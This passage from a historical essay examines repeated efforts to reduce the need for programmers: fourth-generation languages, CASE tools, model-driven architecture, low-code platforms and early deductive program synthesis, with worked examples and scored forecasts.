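Sheidler (1988), writing for Information Builders, which made PC/Focus, objected to the 1988 results in *Comments, with reply on 'Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development'*. He said that a task for which the study had needed a roundabout solution took only 31 lines in his product. Mresse (1988), an academic at Zurich University, questioned the set-up of the experiment in *Comments, with reply, on 'Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development'* and disputed that it showed 4GLs to be unnecessary. Misra and Jalics answered that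 they had never suggested this. Sheidler had an interest in the result, but his example raises a fair doubt, because such a comparison depends on the programmer's skill with each tool as well as on the tools. An expert in PC/Focus might have widened the gap in code size.

### New Jersey's motor-vehicle system

Speed mattered more in a system that thousands of people depended on every day. In 1983 New Jersey gave the accounting and consulting firm Price Waterhouse a no-bid contract to build an online system for the state's driver and vehicle-owner records. The firm used Ideal, a fourth-generation language from Applied Data Research.

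The full system was in place in July 1985. Robert Kline, the acting director of the Division of Motor Vehicles, told a state Assembly committee that nobody in the division had known until then that it would not work, Karen De Masters reported in the *Asbury Park Press*. The system responded slowly and could not support as many terminals as the division needed. Staff fell 1.4 million transactions behind. The state's first assistant attorney general called Ideal "grossly inadequate" for the job.

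Slow response turns into a backlog when transactions arrive faster than the processor can complete them. If each transaction needs half a second of processor time, one processor can complete at most 7,200 an hour. If a less efficient program needs two seconds, the limit is 1,800, and adding terminals only lengthens the queue.

At the New Jersey Assembly Law, Public Safety and Defense Committee's *Public Hearing* (1985) on 8 October, the Price Waterhouse partner William Driscoll said that his firm had settled with the state and promised to finish the system. The day before, it had installed a link to the old database so that the state police could see current licences and registrations. It had also rewritten two major programs in COBOL, which updated registrations and titles, and was testing them. About 20 of its staff were recoding the remaining overnight programs, and he expected them to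 finish by mid-November.

Much of the evidence comes from parties with money or reputation at stake, and the committee was also examining the firm's purchase of tickets to the Governor's Ball. The firm was also reviewing the system's overall architecture, so the language may not have been the only problem. But the firm was under pressure to deliver, and it probably would not have assigned 20 people to rewrite programs in COBOL if it had believed that Ideal could handle the load.

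### Where the gains stopped and what lasted

The 4GLs had a few built-in operations that nearly every business performs on its files: selecting records, sorting them, adding them up and laying out the result. Users had to supply any other rules themselves. EDP Analyzer noted that many of the languages therefore included IF and DO commands for more complex logic, or a link to COBOL. Users who used these were programming again and had to think through every case, just as a programmer would.

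The limit on savings described in the first section applies here. If built-in operations make up 90% of a job, even a perfect tool can make the job at most ten times faster. Built-in operations cover most of a sales report but much less of a payroll, which has local rules for overtime and deductions.

Fourth-generation languages were also limited by the volume of data. If a general-purpose system chooses an inefficient method for a query that someone runs once, it hardly matters, because the manager saves days and the computer takes only seconds longer. New Jersey's programs ran against the records of a whole state, so the inefficiency added up. Programmers had at first doubted FORTRAN because they also expected it to be inefficient.

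*Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* lists SQL, spreadsheets and report builders as results of the 4GL wave. Spreadsheets fit this account only loosely, since VisiCalc, the first successful one for personal computers, went on sale in 1979, before Martin's book. But they work on a similar principle, in that the user writes a formula in a cell and the software determines which other cells to recalculate and in what order.

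SQL lasted partly because it only retrieves and changes data, leaving the rest of the application to other languages. IBM's researchers had hoped that people without programming training would use it. Some analysts and managers do, but a great deal of SQL is now part of programs that professionals write. Report-writing software continued to be used for work that query languages had already taken over from COBOL by 1975. From the 2010s, vendors sold a broader successor, the low-code platform.

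### Scoring Martin's forecast

Martin's preface attaches no year to its main prediction, which makes it unscoreable on a strict reading. The table allows him about ten years.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most computers will work at least partly without programmers | Met | Personal computers ran bought packages and users' own spreadsheets |
| Users will develop applications without programmers | Partly met | They built reports, queries and small files, but rarely large or complex systems |
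| New languages will change the entire fabric of data processing | Unscoreable | Nothing defines how much change would count |

*Software Development, CASE Tools and 4GLs* (MacDonell, 1993), a survey answered by just over 750 organisations in New Zealand, supports the mixed verdict. Many of them used 4GLs or CASE tools, which help professionals design software, but COBOL was still relatively widespread.

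MacDonell also found extensive use of ready-made packages, which Martin's reasoning had left out. One team of programmers can write a package for thousands of computers, so the number of programmers per computer can fall as fast as Martin predicted without users writing any programs.

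## CASE tools and code generated from diagrams

Vendors of fourth-generation languages hoped to let users do without programmers. Other vendors in the 1980s sold software to professional developers, to speed up analysis and design as well as coding. They called it computer-aided software engineering, or CASE, by analogy with the computer-aided design tools of other branches of engineering. The British consultancy Butler Cox (1987) traced the term to a US Department of Defense effort to support complex real-time programs in the Ada language. Suppliers had since begun to promote CASE to departments that wrote ordinary business systems.

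### From a diagram to a program

Analysts already drew diagrams before anyone wrote code. A data-flow diagram shows where data come from, which processes change them and where the organisation stores them. An entity-relationship diagram shows the things a business keeps records about and the links between them. Programmers then copied much of this information into code by hand, and the idea behind CASE was that a machine could do this instead.

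This required three more parts. A shared database held one definition of each item for every diagram to use, a checker compared the diagrams with one another, and a generator turned the stored definitions into code. Eaton's *Seeing through the Smoke* distinguishes three versions of the database. A data dictionary usually holds only the specifications of a system's data, a repository covers the whole system, including its source code and operating instructions, and an encyclopedia falls between them.

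Few CASE products supported all the work from analysis through testing. *Reuse and Productivity in Integrated Computer-Aided Software Engineering* (Banker and Kauffman, 1991) uses the standard categories, in which upper CASE tools support analysis and design, lower CASE tools support code construction and testing, and integrated CASE tools support both. According to Butler Cox (1988), "CASE tool" mostly meant upper CASE at the time. Some design tools could already pass their output to a code generator, but Butler Cox expected a fully integrated set to take several more years.

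Suppose a wholesaler wants a system for taking orders. The analyst draws a box for CUSTOMER, containing a customer number, a name and a credit limit, and a box for ORDER, containing an order number, a date and an amount. She joins them with a line meaning that a customer may place many orders and each order belongs to exactly one customer. She gives each field a type and length, and marks the customer number and order number as identifiers.

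The generator applies fixed rules. Each box becomes a table, each item a column, and each identifier a primary key, which no two rows can share. For the line, the generator copies the customer's identifier into the order table:

```
CREATE TABLE customer (
  customer_no   INTEGER PRIMARY KEY,
  name          VARCHAR(40) NOT NULL,
  credit_limit  DECIMAL(9,2) );

CREATE TABLE orders (
  order_no      INTEGER PRIMARY KEY,
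  order_date    DATE NOT NULL,
  amount        DECIMAL(9,2) NOT NULL,
  customer_no   INTEGER NOT NULL REFERENCES customer );
```

Because of the last column, the database rejects any order that has no customer or names one who does not exist. The same definitions are enough to generate code for an order-entry screen that works as follows:

1. Show a labelled field for each column, with the length given in the diagram.
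2. Read what the clerk types, and reject letters in a number or an impossible date.
3. Look up the customer number and show the customer's name, or an error message if there is none.
4. Store the order and clear the screen.

If the analyst draws a data-flow diagram in which a "print invoice" process uses a delivery address, and no box contains one, the checker also reports the omission. But if two shops sometimes share an order, the line between the boxes is wrong and the checker can't detect the error.

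The diagram also leaves out a lot that the program needs. It contains a credit limit but no rule for using it. If the wholesaler wanted to refuse any order that took a customer's unpaid total over the limit, the analyst would first have to add a record of which orders customers had paid for. Someone would also have to decide on exceptions, such as whether a sales manager could override the refusal.

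The diagram also doesn't show how many rows each table will hold, so someone has to decide whether an index is worth having for performance. If the order table has 5 million rows, 100 to a disk page, finding one customer's orders by reading the whole table takes 50,000 page reads. With an index on the customer number, it takes about two dozen for a customer with 20 orders.

Integrated tools gave designers another notation for such rules. The investment bank First Boston built one of these tools, High Productivity Systems (HPS), for itself. HPS had a "rules language", from which generators produced COBOL, PL/I and C. Anyone who wrote the credit check in that language was still programming, but in fewer languages than before.

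### The productivity claims

In 1987, Datamation, a magazine for data-processing managers, ran the headline "CASE: Cranking Out Productivity". Banker and Kauffman collected productivity claims that varied widely. The third column of the table shows the smallest share of the total work that a tool would have to take over for each claim to be true, assuming it did that share instantly.

| Claim | Equivalent speed-up | Least share of the work |
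|---|---|---|
| IBM, for AD/Cycle: gains of 20–30% | 1.2 to 1.3 times | 17–23% |
| Sony, for a limited range of applications: 600% | 7 times | 86% |
| Highest estimates in the popular press: about 10,000% | 101 times | 99% |

IBM's claim was plausible for a tool that generated tables and screens. To reach the press figure, a tool would also have had to do nearly all the analysis, design and testing. Schwab (2025), a consultant, writes in *Why We've Tried to Replace Developers Every Decade Since 1969* that vendors promised gains of ten times or more, but he cites no source.

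Most customers could not have checked these numbers. Banker and Kauffman cite a survey of 196 firms that used CASE, 74% of which had no programme for measuring productivity.

### IBM's AD/Cycle

Each CASE supplier stored its definitions in its own format, so a customer could not easily draw a design with one company's tool and generate code with another's. In September 1989, IBM announced AD/Cycle, a framework for tools from many suppliers, to solve this problem. Its central component, Repository Manager/MVS, was a mainframe database that would give all the tools a single store of definitions.

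Tech Monitor (1989) reported that IBM would deliver the repository in June 1990, for a one-time charge of $94,000 to $243,000, depending on the size of the computer. Three partners, Bachman Information Systems, Index Technology and KnowledgeWare, would adapt their design tools. More than 30 other firms said they planned products for it. IBM's own generator, Cross System Product, would turn a definition prepared on a personal computer into program code on the mainframe.

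IBM gave up this design within a few years. Tech Monitor relayed a *Computer Weekly* report that IBM had stopped developing the mainframe repository. IBM then issued a statement extending AD/Cycle to small workgroups on local networks. Tech Monitor pointed out that the statement left out the repository. IBM said customers wanted to develop software on a range of hardware and share data without tying everything to a mainframe. Tech Monitor (1993) reported a new promise of a complete version by mid-1994, which would bear little resemblance to the 1989 plan. According to Tech Monitor, IBM later prepared to replace AD/Cycle with a set of network-based tools.

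IBM therefore missed its main goal, and nobody could test its productivity claim on the system it had described. *Framework*, a University of Jyväskylä lecture slide, lists the repository's weaknesses as an inflexible information model, high cost and support for few kinds of computer. George Schussel, an analyst who often met IBM's developers and wrote about AD/Cycle in Datamation (1990), had doubted that such a complex scheme would succeed. He later attributed its collapse to cheaper and more practical client/server methods, in which personal computers and shared servers divide the work.

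### How many people used the tools

*How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption* (Kemerer, 1992) cites a study of CASE tools and techniques one year after their introduction. Nobody used 70% of them, only one group used 25%, and 5% were widely used, but not to capacity. Kemerer mentions neither the sample nor the method, so these figures are only a rough indication, and they are percentages of tools and techniques, not of companies or people.

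The other surveys he cites also show low use, though their percentages have different denominators. In a survey of more than 200 leading organisations, less than a quarter of the staff used upper CASE tools. Only 24% of 63 leading organisations used CASE. One organisation left 80–90% of the packages it had bought unused.

INPUT (1993) interviewed 54 departments that were customers of two leading suppliers, identified only as A and B. More than two-thirds said they used the products for most new development, and about two-thirds used both the design and code-generation functions. But only about one firm in five had most of its developers using the tool, and one-fifth of supplier B's customers admitted having software they didn't use.

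Many organisations also spent only 10–20% of their resources on new development. A department that spent 15% of its effort on new systems and used CASE for two-thirds of that would be using it for 10% of its work. INPUT added that projects using CASE tended to be small. About 30% of the departments used CASE tools for maintenance, but INPUT considered most of these tools little more than improved debugging aids.

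These interviews covered existing customers, so they probably overstate how widely companies in general used CASE. Still, many departments had made it their normal way of building new systems, which is evidence that CASE was not a complete failure.

### Real gains at First Boston

The best-documented success was at First Boston. In 1986 it committed $65 million to a new development method and a new set of trading systems, and the cost later rose as high as $100 million. Its technical staff tried the upper and lower CASE products on the market, found none of them suitable and built their own, HPS. Developers stored each screen, report and rule in HPS's repository as an object that other projects could reuse.

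Banker and Kauffman studied 20 projects from the first two years. They took labour figures from the bank's time records and measured output in function points, a count of a program's inputs, outputs, files, interfaces and inquiries, weighted by complexity. They also calculated the share of each application's objects that its developers had to build new.

| | Year 1 (13 projects) | Year 2 (7 projects) |
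|---|---|---|
| Function points per person-month, all projects | 15.6 | 121.6 |
| Online projects only | 32.1 | 135.4 |
| Overnight (batch) projects only | 9.4 | 38.4 |
| Share of objects built new | 54.9% | 25.3% |

Online and batch projects each improved about fourfold in productivity. The overall rise in the first row is nearly eightfold because the mix of projects also changed. Online systems, which gained most from HPS, made up five of the 13 projects in the first year and six of the seven in the second.

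A second-year project could reuse objects developed in an earlier one, so its own figure overstates its productivity. Adding up the function points and labour for both years gives about 42 function points per person-month. Consultants had estimated 8 to 10 for large financial institutions before CASE, which makes the gain four- to fivefold, not counting the work of building HPS.

First Boston had not measured its productivity before 1987, so this baseline is an estimate. Seven project managers thought that traditional methods would have taken 115% longer to build the same systems, which implies only about a twofold gain. Banker and Kauffman also excluded one very unproductive project, which had suffered from changing specifications and interruptions. A reasonable estimate is a gain of two to five times, far more than IBM claimed for AD/Cycle. Even the bank's best project, at 287 function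 points per person-month, was only about 30 times as productive as the baseline, well short of the hundredfold gain claimed in the press.

The statistical analysis suggests that reuse was the main cause. In the range of projects studied, a 1% reduction in the share of new objects went with 1.92% more output for the same labour. Productivity fell with project size, as doubling the labour yielded only about 46% more function points, other things being equal.

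Most of the evidence on the effectiveness of CASE, including First Boston's baseline, relied on people's perceptions. Iivari (1995) wrote in the abstract that all the empirical research did, but First Boston's labour records and function-point counts were measurements.

### Organisational change

Programmers do not automatically reuse code once a repository exists. *Factors Affecting Code Reuse* describes a large financial institution with an integrated CASE system designed for reuse. After two years, programmers were still missing many opportunities to reuse code because the institution had provided the technology without changing how it organised their work.

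Orlikowski (1993), in *CASE Tools as Organizational Change*, studied how two organisations adopted and used CASE tools over time. She used grounded theory, building an explanation from field observations instead of testing one chosen in advance. She distinguished incremental change, in which an organisation adjusts its way of working, from radical change, in which it adopts a new one. She argued that researchers trying to explain what became of the tools should consider the social context, the aims of the key people and how the organisation introduced them. Two cases cannot show how often each kind of change occurred, but they help explain why the same type of product could have very different results.

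Management also affected who bought CASE. Premkumar and Potter, whose results appear in the University of Texas at Austin's *Studies from the literature (1)* (1998), found that adopters were more likely to have an enthusiastic sponsor and strong support from top management. Adopters also had less technical expertise, so some may have hoped the tool would make up for it.

### Why so many tools went unused

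Kemerer attributed this to the learning curve, which makes the first projects with a new tool slower than projects with the old one. The trade publication *CASE Outlook* advised customers to expect half their normal productivity for six months, normal productivity for the next six, and a gain of 30–50% after that. On those numbers, a team would lose three months' work in the first six months and take 18 to 22 months from the start to break even. A manager who judged the tool after one year would see only a loss.

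That fits the low use after a year, but Kemerer found that the published estimates conflicted. One forecast was that productivity would return to normal in about six months, and another was that it would take more than a year. Yet over a third of the users of lower CASE tools in one survey claimed to be fully proficient within two months, and managers at First Boston reported that developers became productive in two months. The learning curve can therefore explain why customers gave up early, but not why some tools were never used.

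It was also hard to keep the diagrams and the code consistent. Suppose the wholesaler's programmer adds the credit check by editing the generated code. When the analyst later adds a delivery date to the diagram and generates the program again, the new version overwrites the check. If the programmer adds the date by hand instead, the diagram no longer matches the program, and after a few such changes people stop trusting the diagram. Customers could avoid this by making every change inside the tool, as First Boston's rules language allowed, but only if the tool could express everything they needed.

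Schwab says this divergence made maintenance a nightmare, though he offers no evidence. INPUT's finding that few departments used real CASE tools for maintenance is consistent with his account, since changing the code directly would leave the diagrams out of date. Nobody in these studies measured how often the diagrams and code diverged.

Two regions of British Gas ran into difficulties when they set out to rewrite all their corporate systems with Texas Instruments' Information Engineering Facility (IEF), which automated a design method that James Martin had helped to develop. Butler Cox (1991) reported that observers blamed excessive ambition and shortcomings in IEF, including its version control. American Express was also questioning whether IEF suited its multimillion-dollar redesign.

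Incompatible repositories defeated the plan to combine tools from different suppliers. Microsoft and Texas Instruments began another shared repository in 1994, and ADTmag's *The EverChanging Microsoft Repository* (2001) described people still working to link two industry groups' specifications. But incompatibility explains less about low use within a company. Most of INPUT's respondents bought their design and generation tools from a single supplier, and the share of firms where most developers used the tool was about the same for supplier A's integrated product as for supplier B's looser collection.

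Critics also argued that an accurate diagram is as hard to produce as code, which is close to Frederick Brooks's view that the hardest part of software is deciding exactly what it should do. This is true of the credit check, where the analyst has to settle the same rules and exceptions in either notation, but not of the wholesaler's tables and screen, where the drawing replaces a good deal of routine typing. First Boston's experience supports this distinction, because its largest gains came from reusing finished objects, which spared developers the thinking as well as the typing.

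The move to client/server computing did the most damage to the market. Mainframe CASE tools generated programs for a few standard combinations of database and terminal. For client/server systems, INPUT counted more than 400 combinations of operating environment, database and graphical interface, and no tool supplier could afford to support more than a small fraction of them. The graphical interface alone could account for nearly half the code.

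Control over applications was also moving away from central computing departments, the natural customers for CASE. In 62% of the companies with revenues over $1 billion, user departments had more say than the central department did. They tended to prefer ready-made packages that they could install quickly.

This explains why sales levelled off in the early 1990s and why IBM abandoned its mainframe repository. It cannot explain why tools went unused in the 1980s, since most of those tools were for mainframes. Generators could also handle client/server systems. First Boston generated programs for personal computers, minicomputers and mainframes from a single language, though few companies could have justified the cost. IEF outlived the market's decline. Its later owners added generators for C, Java and C#, and Broadcom now sells it as Gen.

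## Model-driven architecture, executable UML and low-code platforms

Each CASE supplier had stored designs in its own format, and IBM's attempt to give them a common store failed. In 2001 the Object Management Group (OMG), a consortium that writes standards for the software industry, tried to standardise the designs themselves. It already managed the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a family of diagrams developed in the 1990s from three earlier design methods.

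### One model for many platforms

OMG's main concern was middleware, the software that lets programs on different computers work together. OMG had its own middleware standard, CORBA, but Java, Microsoft and web-service products competed with it, and a company that switched between them had to rewrite its applications. Soley (2000), in *Model Driven Architecture*, called the problem "middleware proliferation". According to OMG's *MDA Specifications*, the members voted in late 2001 to base their standards on model-driven architecture (MDA).

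Siegel (2001), in *Developing In OMG's Model-Driven Architecture*, sets out the process in three steps. For the wholesaler's order system in the previous section, they would go roughly as follows:

1. Business experts and modellers draw a platform-independent model in UML. It contains an order with a number, a date and an amount, and an operation that accepts an order. A more detailed version adds general technical requirements, for instance that the system must store orders permanently.
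2. A tool applies a standard mapping to produce a platform-specific model. For a Java server, the order might become a stored component with the order number as its key. For web services, the accepting operation might become a message with defined fields.
3. The tool generates source code from the second model, along with the configuration files that tell the server how to run it.

Siegel wrote that MDA would "automatically generate all or most of the running application". He also called MDA applications "future proof", because OMG would add mappings for new platforms as they appeared and companies could then regenerate their software.

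He was more cautious in his technical passages. He listed four ways of getting from the first model to the second, from fully manual to fully automatic, and warned that early versions might need considerable hand adjustment. He also said that programming new algorithms, such as those for financial derivatives, might remain impractical in UML. Changes made directly in the code would not yet flow back to the model, which had also been a weakness of CASE tools. OMG seminar slides likewise describe the code as "partially automatic, partially hand-written".

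Hand-written code weakens the claim about future-proofing. If programmers write a fifth of an application by hand for one platform, they may have to find out which parts of that code depend on the platform, then rewrite much of the code for the next one.

Supporters of MDA compared it with the first compilers. The *Model-driven Architecture (MDA) guide* (2003) notes that programmers who doubted FORTRAN had been wrong. But the FORTRAN compiler translated every statement a user wrote, whereas an MDA tool could leave gaps for programmers to fill.

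### Models that run

Mellor and Balcer (2002), in *Executable UML*, tried to close those gaps by making the model complete enough to execute. Earlier UML did not allow this. It had only a few actions, such as sending a signal and creating or destroying an object, and modellers wrote anything else as text that had no defined meaning in UML (section "Making UML Executable"). In late 2001 OMG added a full set of actions to UML.

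DevX's *Executable UML*, an article for software developers, describes how the parts of an executable UML model fit together. Class diagrams define the data, and state machines define the order in which things may happen. An action language defines the calculations, and packages separate different subjects. A model compiler then translates the model for a particular platform.

Take an order that can be in one of two states, Open or Paid. A new order starts in Open with nothing paid. The state machine fits in a small table:

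| Current state | When a payment arrives | When the order sends itself "settled" |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Stay in Open and run the first procedure | Change to Paid and run the second procedure |
| Paid | The modeller must choose: refund, credit or ignore | Ignore |

The procedures hold the actions. Each vendor had its own notation for them, so this one is only illustrative:

```
Open, when payment(sum) arrives:
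    self.paid = self.paid + sum
    if self.paid >= self.amount
        send settled to self

Paid, on entry:
    send reserve(quantity) to the product of every line of self
```

These lines contain an assignment, a comparison, a conditional branch and messages to other objects, all of which are ordinary features of programming languages. The modeller can also make the same mistakes as a programmer. If the modeller types `>` instead of `>=`, a customer who pays exactly the right amount never gets the goods.

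The action language does save work. The last line reserves stock for every item on the order without an explicit loop, and nothing in the model deals with database calls, memory or the network. The modeller can also test the model before anyone has chosen a platform. These are the benefits of a higher-level programming language, and someone still has to write the program.

DevX forecast that "someday soon" writing an application in Java or C++ would seem as absurd as writing one in assembly language. The forecast cannot be scored because it gave no date, but more than 20 years after Mellor and Balcer's book, programmers still write a great deal of software in Java and C++.

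The article also identified an obstacle in OMG's new standard, which defined what actions meant but not how to write them, presumably because the companies behind the standard already sold tools with their own action languages. According to DevX, modellers would easily learn a second notation. But that would not let them move a finished model between vendors' tools, and portability was the reason for having MDA.

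### How many developers used the models

Most developers never drew the diagrams that MDA needed. For *UML in Practice* (2013), Petre interviewed 50 professional developers over two years, each from a different company. They worked mainly in Europe and North America, in industries from banking to computer games. She asked each whether they used UML, and then how or why not.

Of the 50 software engineers interviewed, 35 did not use UML at all. Eleven used it selectively and informally, often to sketch ideas for themselves or colleagues, and many of them dropped it once it had served its purpose. Three generated code from it, and one added UML diagrams afterwards to satisfy managers or clients. Nobody used it throughout development. Two companies had once committed to doing so, but only some groups within them still did.

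Petre found her interviewees through contacts, conferences and mailing lists, so her counts do not describe developers in general. Even in a random sample, three out of 50 would be consistent with a true share of about 1% to 17%. But she thought any bias was probably towards people with something to say about UML, in which case the real share of users would be lower.

Most of the interviewees who had rejected UML had considered it first, and often had tried it on a project or two. They complained that it covered the software but not the whole system, that clients could not read it, and that nothing checked whether the diagrams were consistent. Petre also cites a 2002 survey of 226 developers by BZ Research, in which about a third used UML and none believed that code generated from models was ready for production.

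Researchers who looked for users of the method found many more. *The State of Practice in Model-Driven Engineering* (Whittle, Hutchinson and Rouncefield, 2014) draws on 450 questionnaire responses and interviews with 22 people at 17 companies. The paper uses "model-driven engineering" for any development that relies on precise models, including MDA. The researchers advertised the questionnaire on software-engineering mailing lists and OMG's website, asking for people with experience of the approach. The responses therefore show that people in many industries used it, but not what share of developers did.

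Whittle and colleagues nevertheless found that only two of their 22 interviewees claimed to use OMG's MDA, and that few companies generated whole systems. Published reports of the effect on productivity ranged from a 27% loss to an 800% gain, but most companies seemed to gain 20–30%, about what IBM had claimed for AD/Cycle in 1989. Training and reorganisation could easily cancel out a gain of that size.

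Savings in coding could also raise costs elsewhere. In one case, the generated code was so hard to read and inefficient that certifying it for government use cost eight times as much. At another company, developers could not fit a compulsory tool into their way of working, so they altered the generated code and avoided the tool when they had to.

The companies that kept the method valued other benefits more than speed. All the interviewees said that modelling made it easier to define a system's overall structure explicitly. A printer manufacturer reported that after ten years of model-driven work, software no longer delayed its new products. This is the company's own account, and nobody can know how it would have fared with conventional programming.

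MDA's main forecast, that tools would generate "all or most" of the typical application, also lacks a date. Tools did not do this between 2001 and 2014, so the forecast missed if that is a fair period to judge it by. It came true in some narrower fields.

### Where code generation took hold

Control software was the clearest success. A car's cruise control, many times a second, subtracts the measured speed from the target speed, multiplies the difference by a constant, adds a second term based on the accumulated difference, and sends the result to the throttle. Engineers already drew such calculations on paper as a few blocks joined by lines. In a tool such as Simulink, which became standard in the car industry, they draw the same kind of diagram, and a generator can turn each block into a line or two of code and arrange the code in the order of the connecting lines.

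Here the drawing contains nearly everything the calculation needs. Engineers can also connect the blocks to a simulated car and adjust the constants before they build anything. *Model-based engineering in the embedded systems domain* (Liebel, Marko and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 113 people who worked on embedded systems, the computers inside cars, aircraft and other machines. Most used models, mainly for simulation, code generation and documentation. They reported higher quality and more reuse, but also incompatible tools and the need for a lot of training.

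Most of Liebel's respondents already worked with models, which inflates the result. Akdur, Garousi and Demirörs (2018) surveyed 627 embedded-software engineers in 27 countries for *A survey on modeling and model-driven engineering practices in the embedded software industry*. Most used UML, but the second most common answer was sketching without a formal language. They also summarise a Brazilian survey of 209 people in embedded software, who used models mainly for documentation and design and generated little code. Models were therefore common in embedded work, but code generation was established only in parts of it.

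A 2011 car industry survey of 67 participants, also summarised by Akdur and colleagues, found that model-based development could cut costs significantly if a company chose its approach well and had an established process. Otherwise it could cost much more than writing the code by hand.

The three people in Petre's study who generated code from UML fit this pattern. They all worked on embedded software or product lines (families of similar products), and they drew the UML after the design had settled. Siegel's success story was equally narrow. Wells Fargo had built a generator for its banking applications and could add a new customer application in weeks or less.

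Whittle and colleagues found that successful companies mostly used small languages designed for their own field rather than general-purpose UML, and sometimes built one with its generator in as little as two weeks. Such companies gained by reusing a language across similar products. If a language takes ten working days to build and saves two days on each product, it makes up the time spent on it by the fifth product. A manufacturer with 20 similar printers would save 40 days. A consultancy that builds a different system for every client may never build five products with the same language. One large consultancy told the researchers that it had used the approach successfully for clients in specific fields but thought it too unlikely to succeed in-house.

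A narrow field also comes with its own vocabulary. Banks and carmakers employ specialists who already draw models, and making an existing drawing precise is easier than starting from nothing. *Model-Based Software Engineering* (Atlee, 2012), a set of course slides on two studies by the same research group, lists other conditions that went with success: a real business need, commitment from both managers and developers, gradual adoption, and software that is one part of a larger product.

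*A taxonomy of tool-related issues affecting the adoption of model-driven engineering* (Whittle, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2017) notes that social and organisational factors are as likely as unsuitable tools to be responsible for the failures. Orlikowski's two earlier studies of CASE tools had also pointed to such factors.

### Low-code platforms and Gartner's forecasts

The research firm Forrester popularised the term "low-code" in 2014 for products that companies such as Mendix and OutSystems were already selling. A user drags fields onto screens to lay them out, fills in forms to define tables and draws the steps of an approval as a flowchart. The platform creates the database and runs the finished application on the vendor's or the customer's servers. It also manages user accounts and supplies ready-made connections to e-mail and other business systems.

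The wholesaler could build its order-entry screen this way, much as with a 1980s CASE tool, and would no longer have to install the result. The credit check still needs a rule, which users of a platform such as Microsoft's Power Apps write as a spreadsheet-like formula. Like 4GLs, low-code platforms thus handle forms, files and reports well but are limited for everything else.

Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on buying technology, forecast in 2019 that low-code would account for more than 65% of application development activity by 2024. In 2021 it forecast that 70% of the new applications organisations developed in 2025 would use low-code or no-code tools, up from less than 25% in 2020. Both forecasts have a date and an author, whereas the predictions from Siegel and DevX lacked at least one of these.

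These forecasts do not clearly define the event they predict. The first does not define "activity", and the choice of unit can determine whether the forecast came true. If a company builds 100 applications in a year, of which 70 are simple low-code forms that take five days each and 30 are conventional systems that take 200 days each, low-code accounts for 70% of the applications but about 6% of the development time.

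| Measure | Low-code | Conventional | Low-code share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Working days | 350 | 6,000 | About 6% |

The company meets the 2019 forecast if measured by number of applications but falls far short if measured by working days. The 2021 forecast is based on the number of applications, so a two-screen holiday form counts as much as a payroll system. It also covers any application that will "use" low-code, which could include a large conventional program with one low-code form.

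Checking either forecast would require a representative survey of companies' new applications, how they were built and how much work each took. Estimates of spending on low-code products are no substitute, because licence fees do not measure how much development customers did. The 2019 forecast therefore cannot be scored, and the 2021 forecast can be scored only after deciding how much low-code an application must contain to count.

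Since 2023 low-code vendors have had to respond to AI systems that write ordinary code from a description, and they have mostly done so by adding such systems to their own products. Microsoft added an assistant to Power Apps in 2023 that drafts a table and screens from a sentence or two, and in November 2025 it previewed a version in which AI agents also draft the requirements. OutSystems introduced a comparable generator, Mentor, in 2024. These launches are evidence of what the vendors thought customers wanted, but not of how many generated applications people kept using.

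AI code generation weakens the case for low-code's visual editors, because a customer who can get a working form in ordinary code has less reason to accept a vendor's format and fees. Somebody still has to host the form, control who can see its data and keep the form working when a connected system changes. A low-code subscription includes much of that work, which may be a better reason to buy one than the visual editor.

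## Program synthesis from logic and from stored programming knowledge

Model-driven tools and low-code platforms generated code from designs that people had already worked out. Some artificial intelligence researchers attempted a harder task, which they called program synthesis. The machine would take a specification of what a program must do and work out the steps itself. From the 1960s to the early 1990s, most of these researchers either derived programs by logical proof or gave the machine a store of programming knowledge, while a smaller group tried to infer programs from examples.

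### Reading a program off a proof

A proof that something exists often shows how to find it. For example, adding 1 to any whole number proves that a larger one exists, and "add 1" is also a program for finding a larger number. In the deductive approach, the user states in logic that for every input there is an output that meets the specification. A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, then has to prove this by constructing the output, and that construction is the synthesized program.

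Manna and Waldinger (1978), in *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis*, a memo that became a journal article in 1980, write each derivation as a table. Each row pairs something still to prove with the output that would be correct if it were proved. Applied to finding the larger of two numbers, *a* and *b*, their method gives this table:

| Row | Still to prove | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *z* is *a* or *b*, and *a* ≤ *z*, and *b* ≤ *z* | *z* |
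| 2 | *b* ≤ *a* | *a* |
| 3 | *a* ≤ *b* | *b* |
| 4 | not (*b* ≤ *a*) | *b* |
| 5 | nothing | if *b* ≤ *a* then *a*, else *b* |

Row 1 is the specification. Row 2 tries *a* as the answer. Since *a* equals itself, only *b* ≤ *a* remains to prove. Row 3 does the same with *b*. Row 4 uses the fact that for any two numbers, either *a* ≤ *b* or *b* ≤ *a*, so if *b* ≤ *a* is false, *a* ≤ *b* is true. Rows 2 and 4 cover opposite cases, and a rule combines their outputs into a conditional. Nothing remains to prove, so the output in row 5 is the finished program.

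The proof guarantees that the program meets the specification, but specifications are hard to write. If the user had forgotten to require that *z* be *a* or *b*, a program that returned some number larger than both would also have met the specification.

Deriving a program that repeats steps requires mathematical induction, in which the proof for one number may assume that the result holds for smaller ones. Manna and Waldinger derive a program that divides *i* by *j* and returns the whole-number part of the quotient. If *i* is less than *j*, the answer is 0. Otherwise, the answer is one more than the answer for *i* − *j*, which the proof may assume the program computes correctly because *i* − *j* is smaller than *i*. To divide 17 by 5, the program goes from 17 to 12, 7 and 2, and returns 3.

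Manna and Waldinger did these derivations by hand. They set out the rules but not a strategy for choosing among them, and they said that no implementation existed. Both of the complete examples in their memo were too hard for DEDALUS, a synthesis system they had built. In *Deductive Synthesis Of The Unification Algorithm*, Manna and Waldinger (1981) then derived a larger program by hand, a matching procedure that theorem provers use.

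In *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, Green (1969) used QA3, a theorem prover at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), to write a program that puts two different numbers in order. The program returns the pair unchanged if the first number is smaller and swaps them otherwise. Green gave QA3 only the six facts that the proof needed.

Green then tried to get QA3 to write a program that sorts a list of any length. He divided the work into two functions, one that inserts an element into a sorted list and one that uses the first function to sort the whole list, and he supplied the induction assumption. QA3 still could not write the sorting function in a reasonable time, although Green found a correct proof himself. It succeeded after he restated the problem with different axioms, the facts from which a proof starts.

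### Why proof search explodes

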